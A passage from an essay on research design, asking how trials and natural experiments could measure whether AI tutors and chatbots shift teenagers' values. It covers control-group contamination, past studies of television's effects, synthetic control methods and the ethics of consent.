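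The American figures for personal use range from 12 per cent to almost 60, and differences in question wording probably explain much of the gap. When Craig feels overwhelmed, she asks a chatbot to help her prioritise her tasks. That fits JED's question, but she might not call it emotional support if Pew asked. Another pupil, Arjun, kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK after a chemistry test he was scared of failing, a question about both school and his feelings.

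Personal conversations matter for our question because they offer more chances to influence values than conversations about quadratic equations do. If Aino asks a chatbot one evening whether to defy her parents, that conversation could affect her priorities more than a month of homework help.

How much pupils use AI also matters, but most of these figures count a single try the same as daily use. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), 77 per cent of American teens have used AI in their free time, but only 47 per cent do so every week. Those who had used it the day before the survey spent about an hour on it, as long as Leena spends with her tutor in a week.

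### Four ways AI reaches the control group

Aino's own chatbot is the most obvious route, and her school can do little about it. Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) reports that 44 per cent of American teens who use AI for schoolwork had run into a block on a school network or device. Of those, 59 per cent switched to a personal device. A lottery might increase home use if pupils who don't get the tutor sign up for ChatGPT instead.

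Classmates who use the tutor can also influence pupils in the control group, which is a reason to assign the tutor at random to whole schools instead of individual pupils. But a pupil in a control school may still have friends at a school with the tutor.

Aino's teacher may also use AI. *Student engagement with AI tools in learning* cites a survey in which 53 per cent of Estonian teachers did so. By March 2026, Apolitical reports, 71 per cent of teachers in the Estonian programme had activated their premium accounts. Many may use them only to plan lessons. But Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, cites an analysis of educators' chats with an AI assistant, in which nearly half of the chats about assessment automated the grading. Teachers who mark by hand don't appear in such data, so it doesn't show what share of all marking AI does. If Aino's teacher uses a chatbot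 to mark essays, the control group gets AI feedback, and Aino can't report it because she thinks it came from her teacher.

AI text also reaches pupils who never ask for it. LSE reports that children often use generative AI without deciding to, because search engines, messaging services and social media build it in. The UK Safer Internet Centre's *Safer Internet Day 2026 Exec summary* (2026) reports that the AI tools young people use most often are voice assistants and AI in search engines. Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) reports that four in ten British teenagers who use AI would trust an AI-generated news article at least as much as a human one. If much of what pupils read and watch leans slightly towards independence, it could influence Aino even if she deleted ChatGPT.

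### How contamination shrinks the result

Suppose we measure exposure on a scale from 0, for a pupil whom AI doesn't reach at all, to 1, for a pupil who gets as much as a full year of tutoring would provide. Full exposure raises independence by 0.20 SD, and half the exposure raises it by half as much. If tutored pupils have an exposure of 0.9 and control pupils 0.6, the trial finds

$$0.20 \times 0.9 - 0.20 \times 0.6 = 0.06 \text{ SD}.$$

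The tutored pupils' values have moved by 0.18 SD and the control pupils' by 0.12 SD, so the difference between the groups is only 0.06 SD. Detecting a difference that small would take about 11 times as many schools as detecting 0.20 SD, because the required sample grows with the square of the ratio between them, $(0.20/0.06)^2$. On our earlier assumptions about Estonian schools, a trial would need about 500 schools instead of 45, and Estonia's programme covers only 154.

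The exposure contrast is the difference between 0.9 and 0.6, which is 0.3. Researchers who know it can divide 0.06 SD by 0.3 to recover the full effect of 0.20 SD, but only if the effect grows in proportion to exposure. A pupil who gets half of full exposure may already have changed as much as she ever will, because further conversations only repeat what she now believes. Or there may be no effect until exposure is very high.

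| How the value responds to exposure | Tutored pupils (0.9) | Control pupils (0.6) | Trial finds | Divided by 0.3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| In a straight line | 0.18 SD | 0.12 SD | 0.06 SD | 0.20 SD |
| Fully by 0.5, then no further | 0.20 SD | 0.20 SD | 0 | 0 |
| Not at all until 0.8, then fully | 0.20 SD | 0 | 0.20 SD | 0.67 SD |

In the middle row, the trial shows no difference between the groups, although both have changed by 0.20 SD. In the last row, the division produces an estimate more than three times the true effect.

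An average exposure of 0.6 can also describe different control groups. Every pupil might get 60 per cent of full exposure, or 60 per cent of pupils might get full exposure and the rest none. If exposure is all or nothing, the shape of the response doesn't matter, because nobody is in between. Dividing by the contrast then gives the average effect on pupils who went from no exposure to full exposure because of the tutor. A survey that asks only whether pupils have ever used AI can't show which of these control groups a trial has.

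### What both groups share

The wider culture can also move both groups equally. Let $b$ be the average score without any AI, $s$ the shift that reaches everyone, and $d$ what the school's tutor adds. The trial then measures

$$(b + s + d) - (b + s) = d.$$

The term $s$ cancels, however large it is. If AI had raised independence by 0.15 SD in the whole cohort and the tutor added nothing, the trial would find zero, just as it would in a country where AI had influenced nobody. A null result may therefore mean that AI influenced nobody or that it influenced everyone equally, and a larger sample wouldn't help researchers tell which. A staggered rollout has the same problem, because subtracting the South's change also subtracts any effect AI had there.

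Researchers should therefore publish how much each group differs from earlier cohorts, as well as how much the groups differ from each other. If both groups are 0.15 SD more independent-minded than fifteen-year-olds were before ChatGPT, values have changed between cohorts, though AI isn't necessarily the cause.

### When contamination changes the question

A large trial of Head Start, a US preschool programme for disadvantaged children, had a similar problem. A lottery decided which children were offered places, but many who lost went to other preschools instead. Using data from that trial, *Evaluating Public Programs with Close Substitutes* (Kline and Walters, 2016) found that Head Start draws roughly a third of its participants from competing preschools, and estimates that it raises test scores about as much as those preschools do.

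Suppose any preschool raises scores by 0.3 SD compared with staying at home. Two-thirds of the children in the trial gain 0.3 SD from Head Start, while the other third would have gained as much at another preschool, so the average effect is 0.2 SD. That is the right figure for an official who wants to know what Head Start adds in a country that already has other preschools, but it understates what preschool does for a child who would otherwise be at home.

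Competing preschools also affect the net cost of Head Start, because many of them receive public money that the government saves when a child moves to Head Start. Kline and Walters show that counting these savings can change the assessment of the programme from negative to positive.

An AI tutor may replace other AI in the same way. The Estonian programme is meant to do this. Apolitical reports that Visak describes its aim as giving students "a pedagogically guided alternative to widely used commercial AI models". Suppose a year of ChatGPT raises a pupil's independence by 0.20 SD and a year with the school's app raises it by 0.12 SD. A trial would find that the app lowers independence by 0.08 SD among pupils who use it instead of ChatGPT, and raises it by 0.12 SD among pupils who would otherwise use no AI.

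A ministry deciding whether to offer the app needs the average effect across pupils who would otherwise use ChatGPT and those who wouldn't, but that figure may go out of date quickly. If half the pupils are in the first group, the average effect is 0.02 SD. If that share rises to 90 per cent, the average becomes −0.06 SD, although the app hasn't changed.

### AI use that nobody assigned

Researchers can sometimes find traces of hidden AI use in pupils' work. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, studied ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths platform that added no generative AI tutoring of its own. They compared word problems with problems that require a pupil to manipulate an interactive graph. A pupil can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds, but a graph problem is much harder to hand over. If pupils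 were using chatbots, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to graph problems after ChatGPT came out.

It fell by 31 per cent over eleven quarters among high-school pupils, compared with 27 per cent among college students and 9 per cent among middle-school pupils. There was no detectable change in Grade 5, where pupils are about ten. This pattern fits the explanation that older pupils work alone more often and have easier access to chatbots.

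Rismanchian and colleagues looked at 12.2 million response times from a college maths placement test to check whether students had become quicker at word problems. Students' time on word problems fell by about 12 per cent relative to graph problems when they took the test unsupervised, but didn't change when they were supervised. If the students themselves had become quicker, their times would have fallen in both settings.

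Accuracy also depended on supervision. In a smaller set of questions that the platform assigned at random, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem, relative to graph problems, fell by 25 per cent under supervision and rose by 85 per cent without it. If 60 per cent of students answered correctly before, a 25 per cent fall in the odds would reduce that to about 53 per cent. However, the data are compatible with a fall in the odds of anywhere from 2 to 44 per cent.

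The researchers inferred these students' AI use from their behaviour rather than observing it. The supervised test also covers only people entering college, so it supports the finding about high-school pupils only indirectly. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns the platform. Even so, it is hard to think of another explanation for students becoming faster and more accurate on word problems only when unsupervised.

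None of this measured values, but it shows how much pupils' habits can change without any school programme. It also suggests that researchers could detect contamination by setting both kinds of problems in tutored and control schools and comparing the times. The method may not work for long, because newer AI systems can interpret images and operate a browser, as Rismanchian and colleagues acknowledge.

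### Measuring exposure in both groups

A more direct approach is to record how much AI every pupil uses, including those in the control schools. Asking pupils is easy but unreliable. In an earlier study of 70 undergraduates, also by Rismanchian and colleagues, more than half of those who showed clear signs of AI use denied it.

Ofcom's *Children's Passive Online Measurement* uses software to track the internet use of British children aged 8 to 14, and a trial could do something similar with families' consent. Fan proposes linking usage records, collected with consent, to independent tests of what people can do without AI. She also distinguishes the kind of help that researchers assign from how much of the thinking the learner does. A log of visits would not show whether Aino asked ChatGPT to criticise her argument or to write the essay for her.

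Logging pupils' own AI use lets researchers calculate the exposure contrast but doesn't increase it. Researchers would need separate records for teachers, and a log of apps may miss AI inside Snapchat or a search page. They also can't treat heavy and light users as if they had been randomly assigned. JED found that young people who turn to AI in distress report worse mental health, but Kayla Anderson, who directs its research, told Chatterjee that the data can't show whether AI use contributes to the distress or distressed students seek out AI.

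### Changing how much AI pupils use

In an encouragement design, researchers randomly choose pupils to receive a nudge, such as reminders or a free subscription, and compare everyone who got the nudge with everyone who didn't. The nudge makes part of pupils' own AI use random. But if most pupils already use AI, the nudge creates little difference between the groups. Raising exposure from 0.6 to 0.75 would produce a difference of only 0.03 SD, and detecting that takes about 44 times the sample needed to detect 0.20 SD.

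Encouraging pupils to use AI less could work better. Suppose researchers pay control pupils to stay off chatbots for a year, and their exposure falls from 0.6 to 0.2 while tutored pupils remain at 0.9. The researchers would then measure an effect of 0.14 SD and need only about twice the sample. They would also detect an effect that stops growing at an exposure of 0.5, because the control pupils would now be below that point.

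However, many pupils may not manage a year without AI. One in five young AI users told Common Sense Media that it would be hard to go even a month without it. And if Aino's values changed during two earlier years with ChatGPT, a year without it might not change them back. The trial would then measure the effect of another year of AI, which could be zero.

### Randomising districts and shares

Assigning whole districts by lottery keeps most of a control pupil's friends, siblings and neighbours in the control group too. This reduces the influence of classmates and friends who have the AI tutor, but leaves fewer units to randomise. It can also limit teachers' use of AI if the control districts agree to hold back marking tools. However, control pupils can still use ChatGPT at home, and both groups of districts share a wider culture.

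To measure classmates' influence instead of avoiding it, researchers can again draw lots first between schools and then between pupils, but let the first lottery also decide what share of each school's pupils will get the tutor. Suppose the results look like this, measured against schools where nobody has the tutor:

| Share of pupils with the tutor | Average among pupils with it | Average among pupils without it | Difference within the school |
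|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0.15 SD | 0.05 SD | 0.10 SD |
| 80% | 0.18 SD | 0.10 SD | 0.08 SD |

The values of pupils without the tutor shift more when more of their classmates have it. The gap between pupils with and without the tutor then shrinks, even though the tutor is influencing everyone more. A researcher who only assigned the tutor by lottery among pupils within schools like these would conclude that it has slightly less effect when more pupils have it.

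This design captures everything that spreads within a school, including any changes the teacher makes for the whole class because some pupils have the tutor. Researchers can't separate the teacher's influence from that of classmates unless they also record what the teacher does. The design also misses anything that spreads between schools.

### Younger pupils

Since AI use rises with age, researchers could study younger children who have barely started using it. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that 36 per cent of American nine-year-olds had used a chatbot or AI companion, compared with 73 per cent of thirteen-year-olds. If exposure were 0.9 among tutored pupils and 0.1 instead of 0.6 among control pupils, researchers would measure 0.16 SD of the 0.20 SD effect.

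This reduces contamination from pupils' own AI use and some of the influence of classmates, because their friends use less AI too. Teachers may still use AI, and children this age already encounter it in other forms. In the UK Safer Internet Centre survey, 88 per cent of eight-year-olds had used voice assistants. The opportunity may not last long. An Estonian survey cited in *Student engagement with AI tools in learning* found that 66 per cent of pupils in grades 3 to 9 had used generative AI in the past month. Even an uncontaminated result for nine-year-olds might not apply to Leena, who is at an age when many people question their parents' rules anyway.

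### Working out a range

When researchers can't reduce contamination any further, they can calculate how large the effect could be. The trial with exposures of 0.9 and 0.6 found a difference of 0.06 SD between the groups. If more exposure never makes pupils less independent-minded, full exposure must raise independence by at least 0.06 SD compared with none, before allowing for sampling error.

The minimum is much higher if we also assume that each additional conversation adds no more than the one before. Under that assumption, the control pupils' exposure of 0.6, which is twice the contrast of 0.3, must have moved them by at least twice 0.06 SD, or 0.12 SD. The tutored pupils must then have moved by at least 0.18 SD.

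Neither assumption sets a maximum, so researchers need outside evidence for one, such as a judgement that an AI tutor is unlikely to have more influence than the German mentors, whose programme achieved 0.27 SD. The range would then be 0.18 to 0.27 SD. If the trial had found exactly zero, the same reasoning would give a range of 0 to 0.27 SD, which includes both no influence and a very large one.

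These ranges can account for pupils' own use, and for classmates' and teachers' influence if researchers manage to include it in the exposure figures. Nobody has a good way to measure how much AI influence a pupil absorbs from the culture around her.

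## Can people with little access to AI serve as a comparison?

If AI is changing the culture that Leena and Aino share, researchers could compare both girls with someone outside it. Noy is also fifteen, but she lives in a Lao village with a poor internet connection and speaks a language that chatbots handle badly. If she values independence less than Leena does, that is very weak evidence that AI changed Leena's values, because fifteen-year-olds in the two countries probably differed just as much before ChatGPT.

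Researchers who studied television had the same problem. They avoided it in a few cases where some people had no signal for reasons that had little to do with their values.

### Places without a signal

In the summer of 1973, psychologists at the University of British Columbia heard of a Canadian town that had no television reception but would get it within a year. They called it Notel and compared it with two similar towns. Unitel received one Canadian channel, and Multitel received that channel and three American networks. Tannis MacBeth Williams, who led the study, describes it in *Telecommunications in Transcultural Perspective*, edited by Steinbring and Granzberg (1980). Her team studied children in all three towns before the signal reached Notel and again two years later, when the median viewing time was 25 hours a week in each town.

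The result closest to our question concerns sex roles. Pupils in grades 6 and 9 rated how well certain behaviours described boys and girls of their own age. A bigger gap between the two ratings counted as a more traditional view. Before television, Notel's boys were less traditional than boys in the other towns, but two years later the boys' views no longer differed between towns. Notel's girls were less traditional than Multitel's at first, but became more traditional than girls in either of the other towns.

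Census data from 1971 showed only slight differences between the towns, and Williams knew of no major social change in them during those two years. But the study had only one town like Notel, so anything else that affected its children could look like an effect of television. Notel's children also became more aggressive in the playground than Multitel's, who had watched American television for longer. Williams suggests that Notel's children may have paid closer attention to television because it was new to them. A study of a village that has just got AI could overstate the lasting effect for the same reason.

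East Germany offers a comparison because, for decades, distance and mountains kept West German broadcasts from about a tenth of its population, mainly around Dresden and in the far north-east. Bursztyn and Cantoni, in *A Tear in the Iron Curtain*, mapped the signal using the transmitters' position and power and the terrain. In a 1985 survey of young people, 68 per cent in the district of Dresden said they never watched Western television, compared with under 2 per cent in the district of Cottbus, where the signal was somewhat stronger.

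Several other facts make this comparison credible. In 1955, before Western television was popular, the districts with and without reception had almost the same population density, retail sales and savings. Only about 2.5 per cent of East Germans moved home each year, so few can have chosen where to live based on television reception. People around Dresden also owned plenty of television sets, so they had television without the Western programmes.

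After reunification, East Germans could buy the products they had seen advertised on West German television. In 1993, households in areas with reception spent 1.5 per cent more on a type of product for every extra minute a day it had been advertised there in the 1980s. By 1998 this difference had vanished. But Hennighausen (2012), in *Exposure to Television and Individual Beliefs*, found that East Germans who had received Western television were more inclined to think that success depends on effort rather than luck, and this difference apparently lasted for up to ten years after reunification.

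Fieles-Ahmad and Kvasnicka (2026), in *Western TV and Crimes against Foreigners in East Germany*, estimate that access to Western television reduced serious attacks on foreigners in the early 1990s by 1.9 per 100,000 residents, which is more than the average rate of 1.7. They adjusted for unemployment, distance from the western border and other factors. But the 25 counties without reception lie in two clusters, so something else particular to those two areas could explain part of the difference.

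In the United States, reception also determined which children could watch *Sesame Street* when it began in 1969. Many stations broadcast it on UHF, which had a shorter range and which many sets couldn't pick up, so about a third of the population couldn't receive it. Kearney and Levine (2016), in *Early Childhood Education by MOOC*, compared children aged six or under in 1969 with older ones, in counties with better and worse reception. Young children with better reception were later 14 per cent more likely to be in the right grade for their age. The final version, *Early Childhood Education by Television*, also reports better school performance, particularly for boys, but its estimates of effects on education and work in adulthood are generally too imprecise to show whether the benefit lasted.

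### Who still lacks AI?

People in Noy's village didn't choose to have a poor internet connection, just as people around Dresden didn't choose to have poor television reception. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI, which are electricity, an internet connection and computing. But these people tend to be poorer than those who have the basics, and poverty may affect how much families value obedience and security. Noy's connection also limits her access to social media and foreign films. Comparing her with Leena would therefore measure the effect of the whole internet, as if Dresden had had no television sets at all.

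Some of these places will probably stay unexposed for years. Microsoft (2026) reports that 27.5 per cent of working-age people in the Global North used AI in early 2026, compared with 15.4 per cent in the Global South, and that the gap was widening. But a new phone mast could end a particular village's isolation within weeks. Badly equipped schools in a connected country may be a better comparison, since their pupils share a curriculum and national media with everyone else. Global Times' *AI can assist preparation for taking 'gaokao' exams* (2026) quotes a teacher at a county school in Shandong, in eastern China, who says that hardware and teachers' understanding are both obstacles to using AI there. But her pupils may have chatbots on their phones.

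Language offers a better comparison, because someone can have a good internet connection and social media but no chatbot that works well in her language. Microsoft found lower AI use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where people mostly speak languages with little digital text, even after adjusting for income and internet access. Researchers could compare two language groups in the same region, if the values questionnaire works the same way in both languages. The groups may still differ in religion or in how the state treats them, and pupils who switch to English to use AI may be unusually ambitious.

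This opportunity may not last long. Microsoft attributes part of the recent acceleration in AI adoption in Asia to models' better command of Asian languages. Such improvements could also help researchers, however. If an update suddenly made chatbots fluent in Lao, it would reach Noy's classmates on a date that nobody in Laos had chosen, much as television reached Notel. A gradual improvement would be harder to study.

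Religious communities that restrict technology, such as some Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jewish groups, may avoid AI for decades, but they would do so because of the values we want to measure. Difference-in-differences would remove a fixed gap in values between these communities and everyone else, but their membership also changes. If the most independent-minded young people leave, the community's average independence falls without anyone changing their mind, as can also happen with migration. Researchers would have to keep surveying those who leave, even though some of them will start using AI.

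Families and schools that opt out pose a similar problem, since parents who refuse an AI tutor may raise their children differently in other ways. The children are also unlikely to stay unexposed for long, because a new head teacher can change a school's policy, and a child whose parents refuse the school's tutor can use a friend's phone.

People in countries that block foreign AI services may still use AI. TechRadar's *VPN downloads skyrocket following Italy ChatGPT ban* lists Russia, China, Iran and North Korea among those that block ChatGPT. Yet Xinhua's *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats* (2026) describes a pupil in Tianjin who uploads photos of her wrong answers to an AI tool and asks for an explanation and similar questions. Comparing her with Leena would mean comparing users of two kinds of AI in countries with very different schools and media. The blocks could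 last for many years, but they are a poor measure of how much AI people use. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that estimates for Russia, Iran and parts of China are especially uncertain.

People who left school before ChatGPT appeared were schooled without AI, but their adolescence also differed from Leena's in other ways. Many now use chatbots at work or university, so the survey answers they gave at fifteen are a more useful comparison than the answers they would give today.

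### A month without ChatGPT

AI services sometimes become unavailable for reasons unrelated to their users' values. Most of these interruptions are outages, which usually last hours. But in spring 2023, Italy's data protection agency blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and the ban lasted one month, according to Olin Business School's *A cautionary tale* (2023).

Even when Italy blocked ChatGPT, many people there may have kept using it. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two business days of the block and then recovered. The study also found that people made more use of tools for bypassing the block. TechRadar cites an estimate that traffic through virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, rose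 by 400 per cent, but the estimate comes from a company that sells them.

China's interruptions are shorter and narrower. During the university entrance exam in June 2026, AI companies planned to disable features that solve photographed questions, but only during exam hours, while everyday chat continued as normal, according to 세계일보's *中, 대입시험 기간 AI 문제풀이 기능도 통제* (2026). When 伍 and 霍 (2026), in *高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑？*, sent a mock exam paper to the chatbot Doubao on the first morning, it replied that the feature was closed and would reopen after each exam. Pupils could still have asked it about values, such as whether to defy their parents. The restrictions also applied nationwide at the same time, so no region can serve as a comparison.

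Blocking pupils' access to AI for a few weeks would reveal little about its effect on their values, even if the block were perfectly enforced. Suppose AI shifts pupils' values by 0.20 SD over the 105 school weeks of upper secondary school, by the same amount each week, and the effect never fades. A four-week block would then make a difference of less than 0.008 SD. Under our earlier assumptions about Estonian schools, a trial would need about 31,000 schools to detect that difference.

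A block would have a larger effect if values drift back once the conversations stop. In our earlier example, where weekly sessions build up an effect of 0.05 SD and a fifth of it fades each week, four weeks without AI would reduce the effect to 0.02 SD. But an effect that fades this quickly would mostly disappear over a summer holiday. A short interruption is therefore best at detecting short-lived changes, which matter least for a generation's values.

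### Mixing several places

No single country may resemble Leena's closely enough, but a mixture might. In the synthetic control method, researchers choose a weight for each unexposed place so that the weighted average follows the exposed place's past as closely as possible. The estimated effect at a later date $t$ is

$$Y_{1t} - \sum_j w_j Y_{jt},$$

where $Y_{1t}$ is the exposed place's score, $Y_{jt}$ is the score of unexposed place $j$, and the weights $w_j$ are never negative and add up to 1.

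Suppose pupils in one country start using AI after 2022, while pupils in A and B don't. Their average scores for independence are:

| | 2014 | 2018 | 2022 | 2028 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Exposed country | 44 | 46 | 49 | 54 |
| Country A | 40 | 43 | 44 | 45 |
| Country B | 48 | 49 | 54 | 57 |
| Half A, half B | 44 | 46 | 49 | 51 |

Before 2022, an equal mixture of A and B followed the same path as the exposed country, although neither did on its own. By 2028 the exposed country is 3 points above the mixture. Difference-in-differences would have given 4 points with A alone as the control and 2 points with B alone.

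With only three earlier surveys to match and dozens of countries to choose from, some mixture of countries will probably fit by luck. Kreitmeir and Raschky could use this method in Italy because they had daily figures on internet searches and on the use of Tor, a network that conceals its users' locations, but values surveys usually take place years apart.

The unexposed places must also stay unexposed, and nothing else may disrupt their values in the meantime. A war in country B would distort the comparison even if the weighted average had perfectly matched the past of Leena's country. A weighted average also can't exceed its highest member, so if pupils in Leena's country already valued independence more than pupils in every low-access country, no set of weights would reproduce their past. Regions of one country, or neighbouring language groups, would probably fit better than distant countries.

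Researchers can check whether a gap is unusual by treating each unexposed place as if it were the exposed one and repeating the calculation. If they do this for 19 places and none shows as large a gap, the real gap ranks first out of 20. With only A and B, it could rank no better than first out of three, which could easily happen by chance.

### Withholding a useful tutor

A government could create a comparison group by keeping AI tutors out of one region for ten years. If the tutors help pupils learn, that region's children would learn less for the sake of research that mostly benefits others. They couldn't make up those years later, and they would be too young to give meaningful consent to such a long experiment.

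Giving the tutor to everyone at once is also risky, because if it changes pupils' values in ways their families would reject, a whole cohort will have changed before anyone can tell. While the benefits are uncertain, or there aren't enough licences for every school, a delay of a year or two assigned by lottery seems defensible. The case for delay weakens as evidence of learning gains accumulates. Extra lessons from human teachers could compensate the pupils who wait, but the study would then compare the AI tutor with extra human teaching.

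*Sesame Street*'s evaluators formed a comparison group without withholding the programme from anyone. In their first trial they encouraged some children to watch, but the comparison failed because so many of the others watched too. The next year they worked with low-income families who had little chance of receiving the programme. They gave a randomly chosen group access to it, through cable television in one city and UHF converters in another. Kearney and Levine calculate that this group's vocabulary scores rose by 0.36 standard deviations relative to the control group's.

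Researchers could do the same where pupils have no AI. They could draw lots among villages like Noy's and give the winners tablets that run only an AI tutor. Because the tablets wouldn't run social media, the trial would also separate its effect from that of AI. The trial wouldn't deprive any village of anything, provided it didn't delay a planned connection. But parents should know that the tutor may favour values from elsewhere, and the villages should be free to withdraw.

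### Surveying before AI arrives

Williams's team heard about Notel in the summer, and television arrived that November. If they had heard a year later, they would have had no record of the children's attitudes before television. Researchers can avoid this problem by surveying low-access populations now, even if nobody has yet planned a trial there.

Researchers should survey places with little access to AI at the same time as similar places that already have it, and include two or three cohorts to check for earlier trends. They should also ask about phones and chatbots, because some villages that look unconnected may not be. If families agree to a follow-up, researchers can see how the same children change once AI reaches them.

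Some of these surveys won't be useful, because some places will stay offline and others will get AI too gradually. But data can also become useful in ways nobody planned. In 1985, an East German institute asked young people about Western television, and economists later used their answers to study shopping in reunified Germany.

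## Can the tutor's influence be told apart from everything that came with it?

Researchers who can't find enough pupils without AI can compare pupils who all have it. Suppose Leena's school assigns each pupil by lottery to one of two versions of its tutor. Both versions use the same model and explain photosynthesis in the same way. On moral essays, version A's questions are mostly about what the writer believes, while version B's are equally about what she believes and what she owes other people. Phones, friends and other outside influences should affect both groups alike. If pupils with version A value independence more by June, and the gap is too large to be luck, the difference between the versions caused it.

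### Comparing one tutor with another

Researchers have already run trials like this, though mainly to study learning. *The Double-Edged Sword of AI* (Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte, 2025) reports one with 2,440 Belgian pupils learning about income tax. The researchers randomly assigned pupils within each classroom to ordinary course materials, a generic chatbot or a chatbot tailored to the curriculum. The tailored chatbot raised the module's completion rate by 9.7 percentage points compared with ordinary materials, and the generic one lowered it by 5.0.

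Unlike the other chatbot, the tailored one knew the Belgian tax code and adapted to pupils' answers, so we can't tell which feature mattered. About three-quarters of the pupils never completed the final test, so the effect on learning is uncertain. Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte estimated it at 0.036 SD in their August draft, but the trial's registry entry, *The Tailoring Premium* (De Witte and Polanco-Jimenez, 2025), gave 0.126 SD by November. The entry also lists attitudes, motivation and self-confidence among the main outcomes, so a similar trial could easily include a values questionnaire.

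A trial in Taipei came closer to changing a single feature. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 770 high-school pupils who spent five months learning to program in Python with the same chatbot and course materials. Half got practice problems in a fixed order, from easy to hard. For the others, an algorithm chose each problem's difficulty. Pupils with the personalised order scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a final exam taken without digital devices.

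But changing the order also changed how long pupils practised. According to The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor*, pupils with the personalised order spent about an hour on each module, and the others spent half an hour or less. If Leena's classmates enjoyed version A more and used it for twice as long, the extra time could explain a difference in values even if the comments had no influence. Pupils who disliked version B might also take their essays to ChatGPT. Visak, the head of the Estonian programme, asked in Eesti Elu why a student would choose a tool that helps them learn over one that answers instantly. So researchers should record how much pupils in both groups use the tutor and other chatbots.

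Researchers should also avoid telling pupils which version of the tutor they have, since a pupil who knows that hers favours independence may answer the survey accordingly. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) shows how to do this with essay feedback. It compares a chatbot that follows a structured series of Socratic questions with one that runs on a single tutoring prompt. Both had instructions not to write students' essays for them, and the researchers introduced each simply as "the chatbot".

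On our earlier assumptions, a lottery assigning about 12,500 pupils to one version or the other would be enough to detect a difference of 0.05 SD between the two. This requires that all the pupils answer the final survey and that none of them share their tutor's comments with classmates who have the other version.

The main limitation is that this design can't measure the total effect of AI tutoring. Suppose any AI tutor changes independence by $c$, perhaps because pupils get used to discussing moral questions in private. The particular comments of versions A and B add $f_A$ and $f_B$. The trial measures

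$$(c + f_A) - (c + f_B) = f_A - f_B.$$

If $c$ is 0.10 SD, $f_A$ is 0.05 SD and $f_B$ is zero, the trial will show a difference of 0.05 SD between the versions, although version A has changed pupils by 0.15 SD. A difference of zero would mean only that the two versions had the same effect. Still, a supplier that found a difference would know which feature to change.

### Varying a tutor's values with children

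The comparison with the most statistical power would use two tutors that push pupils' values in opposite directions. If one raised independence by 0.05 SD and the other lowered it by 0.05 SD, the difference between the groups would be twice as large as if either tutor were compared with one that had no effect, and the trial would need only a quarter as many pupils. But researchers would then be building a tutor to push children in a direction nobody had chosen for them.

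Comparing the tutor a school already uses with a more balanced version is easier to defend, because no pupil would get a more slanted tutor than she would have had anyway. Researchers could also keep both versions' comments within the range of what teachers at the school already say.

Experiments with adults rely on debriefing. Hackenburg and colleagues debriefed their participants at the end of the session. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), Zhu and colleagues' report on an experiment in arguing with chatbots, says participants learned the study's specific aims only afterwards. Researchers could tell Leena in June which values her tutor favoured, but telling her might not undo a year's influence, and by then she might agree with the tutor.

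A small test with transcripts can show how children react to a new version of a tutor before any of them uses it. *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) showed 284 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 15 two matched transcripts of a chatbot responding to an everyday social problem. In one, the chatbot used warm, personal language, and in the other it stressed that it wasn't human. The children preferred the warm style more often than their parents did. Children who preferred it had poorer relationships with family and friends, and more stress and anxiety, than the other children. So a trial that varied a tutor's warmth might affect vulnerable pupils most, and their parents might not anticipate the appeal.

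Parents should therefore see examples from both versions before they consent. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026) relied on head teachers' consent for a science revision trial that they considered low-risk and routine. They cite evidence that asking parents to opt in can bias a sample. This is a real drawback, but a trial that deliberately varies moral feedback isn't routine. An independent committee should also decide in advance how large a shift, or what signs of distress, would end the trial.

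### The matching test

Researchers can also test whether pupils' values move in the directions the tutor favours. They measure the tutor's values and find the questions on which these differ from local opinion. They then publish a predicted direction of change for each question before looking at how pupils changed.

Suppose the North of Leena's country has the tutor and the South does not have it yet. Pupils in both regions rate five statements from 0 to 100 before the tutor arrives and again two years later. Independent raters read the tutor's comments on essays about each topic to place it on the same scale.

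| Statement | Pupils before | Tutor | Prediction | Change in North | Change in South | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| I decide for myself, even if my family disagrees | 60 | 80 | Up | +4 | +2 | +2 |
| I keep my family's customs | 55 | 40 | Down | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| I follow an unfair rule until someone changes it | 45 | 60 | Up | −1 | −3 | +2 |
| I avoid taking risks | 50 | 70 | Up | +1 | −2 | +3 |
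| I want to do better than others | 50 | 30 | Down | +3 | +2 | +1 |

Only three of the five changes in the North go in the predicted direction, but four do after we subtract the change in the South. The statement about unfair rules is especially useful. Pupils in both regions became less willing to follow such rules, but their willingness fell less in the North, and a general trend towards independence wouldn't explain that difference.

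Four matches out of five are still weak evidence. If each direction were a coin toss, at least four would match about 19 per cent of the time. With 20 statements, at least 16 would match only 0.6 per cent of the time. But the answers are related, since a pupil who starts making her own decisions may also care less about family customs, so 20 statements aren't 20 separate tests. If many districts took part, researchers could allow for this by repeatedly shuffling which districts counted as having the tutor, much as the Chinese textbook study shuffled its starting dates.

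Regression to the mean can create false matches too if researchers pick the statements on which pupils happened to score furthest from the tutor in the first survey. They can avoid this by using one sample to choose the statements and another to measure the change.

Other sources with the same values are harder to rule out. Visak told Eesti Elu that AI handles Estonian only at a "good enough" level and often misses cultural nuances. If an Estonian tutor's comments reflect American norms, pupils may also be picking up those norms from films and social media. The best statements are those on which the tutor's comments differ from both local opinion and the media pupils watch. Researchers should also measure the tutor's profile in the language pupils use, because the same model's comments may differ between Estonian and English.

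### Tracing words instead of values

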